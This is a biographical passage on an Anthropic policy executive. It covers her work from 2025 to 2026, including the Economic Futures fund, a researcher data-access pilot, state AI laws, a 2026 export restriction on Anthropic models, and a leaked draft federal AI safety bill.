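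In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic committed $10 million to expanding the program. In June 2026, it committed $200 million to a successor, the Economic Futures Research Fund. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* and *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) both give the $200 million figure. The research agenda, from July, invites proposals but lists no grants already made. Heck had been promoted to a different job in mid-2025, and neither text mentions her.

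The fund reversed an important part of the original design. Anthropic had found it hard to manage many small grants at once, so it now plans to support projects costing $5 million to $30 million and won't directly fund anything below $1 million. At that size, $200 million would pay for about seven to 40 projects. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, but individuals can no longer apply on their own behalf.

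Heck had wanted to find out what was happening first and discuss remedies if they proved necessary. The fund mainly tests remedies, such as long-term basic income, guaranteed jobs for displaced workers and tax credits for firms that keep their staff. Anthropic published this agenda in the same week as McCrory's finding that unemployment had not materially risen. Testing remedies this early is defensible, because a trial of basic income takes years and would come too late if it began only after mass layoffs. But it means Anthropic now considers serious disruption likely enough to spend heavily on, a stronger position than Heck was willing to take in 2025.

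### Who controls the data

Outside economists can study unemployment from government figures, but they depend on Anthropic for data on how people use Claude, because the company holds the conversations and decides what to release. DeVaan, who studies the donations of the very rich, told Fortune (2026) that governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms rather than leave it to the companies.

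Anthropic accepted part of this criticism in August 2026. It wrote that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use, and that the analyses they publish "often answer the lab's questions" rather than outside researchers'. It responded with a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford, together with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, material that might help people misuse Claude, and accuracy. The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

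The outside groups chose their own questions and drew their own conclusions, but Anthropic controlled their access to the data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says the company picked partners it already knew, ran every query on its own servers and gave the researchers only grouped results. It removed or edited results covering roughly 3% to 4% of conversations in each study, and had the final say on what to share. Much of this was justified by privacy, and a team at Imperial College London tried to identify users from the results and failed. Anthropic found the pilot slow and costly to run, and has not decided how far to expand it.

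The more serious gap for research on jobs is that the pilot covered only individual subscribers and free users. Anthropic left out business customers and companies that build Claude into their own software, and employers replacing staff with AI would most likely be in those groups.

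## Leading external affairs and public policy at Anthropic, mid-2025 to December 2026

Heck had wanted the Economic Futures Program to be as politically agnostic as possible. Her next job at Anthropic began during a partisan argument about whom the company hired.

### The 2025 promotion

In June 2025, after months of searching, Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. According to The Information, this was a change of direction. Several people who had worked for Biden had joined Anthropic earlier that year, and two people with knowledge of the matter said those hires had annoyed the Trump administration's AI officials. After more internal discussion, the company called off the hire and promoted Heck, a veteran of the Obama administration. Reporters still used her old title on June 27, so she was probably promoted in the last days of June or later that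 summer.

The change probably displeased officials who already thought Anthropic leaned Democratic, but the order of events doesn't show that Anthropic dropped the candidate for being a Republican. Heck had been at the company for about a year and already worked with policymakers, both ordinary reasons to prefer an insider.

Her experience was unusual for the job, however. She had spent most of her career on programs and partnerships, and her biographies mention no work as a lobbyist. Jack Clark, the co-founder then in charge of policy, told The Information that Anthropic was hiring another government relations person, who would report to Heck and be its main contact in Washington. Clark declined to say whether this person was a Republican or a Democrat. The new hire presumably handled much of the daily contact with officials. Heck's biography at Amigos de las Américas gives her location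 as San Francisco.

By October, criticism from David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", had raised questions about Anthropic's standing with the administration, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic, like every major AI company, had hired "Republicans and Democrats alike", and that it chose people for their expertise, integrity and competence. He added that its advisory council included senior former Trump officials.

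Amodei gave no numbers and did not mention the canceled hire, so his reply answered the general complaint better than it answered The Information's story. He was more specific about policy. Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and held a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. It had opposed one provision of the president's 2025 budget bill, a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed that provision 99 to 1, so Anthropic's opposition was hardly partisan.

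### Head of external affairs

Heck was promoted to head of external affairs. Anthropic later wrote that she had "joined" the company in that role, but this must be a simplification, since she had already been running policy programs and partnerships there.

Amodei wrote in his statement that Anthropic's head of external affairs, whom he did not name, had attended an event of the White House's AI Education Taskforce. This was almost certainly Heck, the only person known to have held that title. Anthropic used the event to announce three commitments on AI education, including $1 million over three years for PicoCTF, a Carnegie Mellon University program that teaches cybersecurity to middle and high school students. The event was close to Heck's earlier government work on youth programs and with private partners, and it gave Anthropic a way to cooperate with an administration that distrusted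 it.

Her most widely reported statement from this period was about New York's RAISE Act, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced AI models. From January 1, 2027, the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for handling severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

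Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on December 19, 2025. The next day, TechCrunch quoted Heck as saying that it and a similar California law, SB 53, "should inspire Congress to build on them". She probably made the remark to *The New York Times*. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support for the law to the newspaper.

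Eight days before the signing, Trump had issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a light-touch national policy. Heck was praising the kind of law the White House was trying to remove. Her position was still close to OpenAI's. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the two state laws "a big step in the right direction" but said a single national standard was still best. Amodei had also written in October that he preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws. Heck put more weight than Lehane on the state laws as a starting point.

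The law Heck endorsed was also much weaker than the bill the legislature had passed in June. That version had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology lobbyists then negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. The bill's sponsors kept some stricter parts, such as a 72-hour deadline for most incident reports, compared with 15 days in California.

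Anthropic had already backed the California law and published its own safety policy, so the New York law added few new duties. Supporting it had little downside for the company beyond some further friction with the White House.

### The reorganization of March 2026

On March 11, 2026, Anthropic separated its research on AI's effects from its advocacy. Clark became head of public benefit and took charge of the new Anthropic Institute. Heck succeeded him as head of public policy and reported to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and another co-founder, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*.

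The institute combined three existing research groups. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what AI systems can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effects on jobs and the economy. Heck's team was to cover the areas where, in Anthropic's words, the company "has defined priorities and perspectives". In 2025 she had told reporters that research on AI and jobs should not start from predetermined views, but she was now in charge of promoting views the company had already reached, while the economists moved to Clark's institute.

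A good argument for the split is that outside economists have less reason to suspect researchers of producing material for lobbyists if the two groups have different bosses. Anthropic did not separate them completely, though, since it also said that the institute's findings would inform how the whole company acts.

Anthropic planned to triple the policy team and open its first Washington office that spring. Its federal affairs staff already included registered lobbyists from both parties. The expansion came weeks into a dispute with the Pentagon, which labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

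### Priorities and the argument about growth

Anthropic listed five priorities for Heck's team. *Policy*, an undated company page from 2026 that does not name Heck, explains what Anthropic wants in each area. All five areas also affect Anthropic's business.

| Priority | What Anthropic wants | Anthropic's own stake |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety and transparency | developers must publish evaluations of catastrophic risks and summaries of safety tests | it already publishes much of this, so a rule would mainly affect competitors that do not |
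| Protection for energy customers | AI companies pay for the power lines, substations and higher electricity prices that their data centers cause | it has promised to do this for its own data centers |
| Infrastructure | faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear power and for long-distance power lines | it is investing $50 billion in American computing infrastructure |
| Export controls | strict limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to authoritarian countries | limits would slow its Chinese competitors |
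| Democratic leadership in AI | democratic governments use AI much more widely | it offers versions of Claude made for governments |

A policy can be good and still benefit the company that supports it. Anthropic has also accepted some costs for these positions. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the company had given up significant short-term revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Still, officials hearing from Heck's team had reason to check each proposal against the third column.

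Heck told Axios that "the window to get policy right is closing", because AI was advancing faster than any earlier technology. She said Anthropic was building a bipartisan team because it believed "smart policy can accelerate American innovation and economic growth". The argument suited its audience, an administration that mostly treated AI regulation as an obstacle to American companies.

Whether Heck is right depends on the policy. Faster permits for power plants would clearly help the industry grow. Export controls reduce American chipmakers' sales in the short run, and their supporters value them mainly for keeping China behind. Transparency rules are harder to judge. Anthropic argues that they improve public trust, which could bring in more customers, but they certainly add paperwork and may not increase trust.

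In June 2026, three months later, the Trump administration gave a better argument for rules by acting without a settled procedure. It barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 is highly capable at hacking and was available only to selected institutions, while Fable 5 is a version with added safeguards for the general public. Officials feared that someone could disable those safeguards. Anthropic temporarily suspended both models worldwide, and even its own foreign employees lost access.

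Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that the government had blocked Fable 5 in a "terrible ad hoc fashion", and that this had damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology. He thought a formal mechanism that companies could quickly challenge in court would be much better. Although he criticizes Anthropic's lobbying, his point supports Heck's general claim, since a known procedure would probably have disrupted business less than a sudden ban.

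Heck took part in the talks that followed. On June 14, she and co-founder Tom Brown joined calls with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to explain the company's technical safety measures, according to *Anthropic Dispatches Delegation to Washington to Negotiate Mythos Export Controls* (Kim, 2026). The article is a machine translation and relies on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, so the details may be slightly off, but it is the clearest evidence that Heck dealt directly with senior Trump officials, a year after Anthropic chose her over a Republican.

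The talks went fairly well. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) reported that staff were due at the White House the next day. By June 27 the Commerce Department had allowed some access to Mythos 5 again, and insiders expected Fable 5 to return soon, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Heck's share of the credit is hard to estimate because officials' doubts were largely technical and Anthropic had also sent technical experts to Washington.

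### A new chief global affairs officer

On August 4, 2026, Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic said he would lead its work on policy, international engagement and government relationships worldwide. Cuéllar had been a justice of the California Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution. He had also co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53. To take the job, he gave up his role as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he had held since January. The trust is an independent body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

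Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, wrote that Cuéllar would report to Daniela Amodei and that his duties included managing relations with the US government. Anthropic had again given a senior policy job to someone who, like Heck, had worked in the Obama White House. A company spokesperson described him as a consensus builder. Oren Cass, a friend of Cuéllar's who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, said he would be "open-minded" toward the Trump administration's positions.

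Heck probably now reports to Cuéllar rather than Daniela Amodei, because his job covers all of policy and her team is the public policy team. But neither Anthropic's announcement nor Dastin's report mentions Heck, and no source confirms who she has reported to since August.

The latest dated source that calls Heck head of public policy is Kim's article of June 15, which was published before Cuéllar's appointment. An undated biography at Amigos de las Américas appears to be later. It gives the same title below a banner inviting applications for the summer of 2027, which suggests that the page was online in the second half of 2026. This is only weak evidence that she still held the job then, because organizations often change a banner without checking the biographies under it. With no report of a departure or a new title, it is reasonable to assume that she kept it.

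Other people have since become more visible in Anthropic's dealings with Washington. In early September, Brown had a headlining spot at a G20 innovation meeting in North Carolina. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) described him as taking a more prominent role in the company's relationship with the White House. Lutnick said at the meeting that the administration now trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked".

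### The leaked draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Critics objected that this made dangerous models too hard to stop, and that the independent evaluators who checked models would need no license and could compete to offer the easiest inspection. They also objected that the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the main subjects of the New York law that Heck had wanted Congress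 to build on. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team and may be the Washington lead Clark described in 2025, responded for the company in a statement that Mowshowitz quoted at length. Cimino said the draft translated ideas that Anthropic had promoted for months and left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states clearly kept an important role, for instance in setting standards for evaluators. He defended requiring a court's approval as a guard against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use the power. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz welcomed little of this, because Cimino had said Congress should override state laws only with a very strong federal standard,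 and Mowshowitz thought the draft lacked one. It is not publicly known whether Heck had any part in writing the draft.
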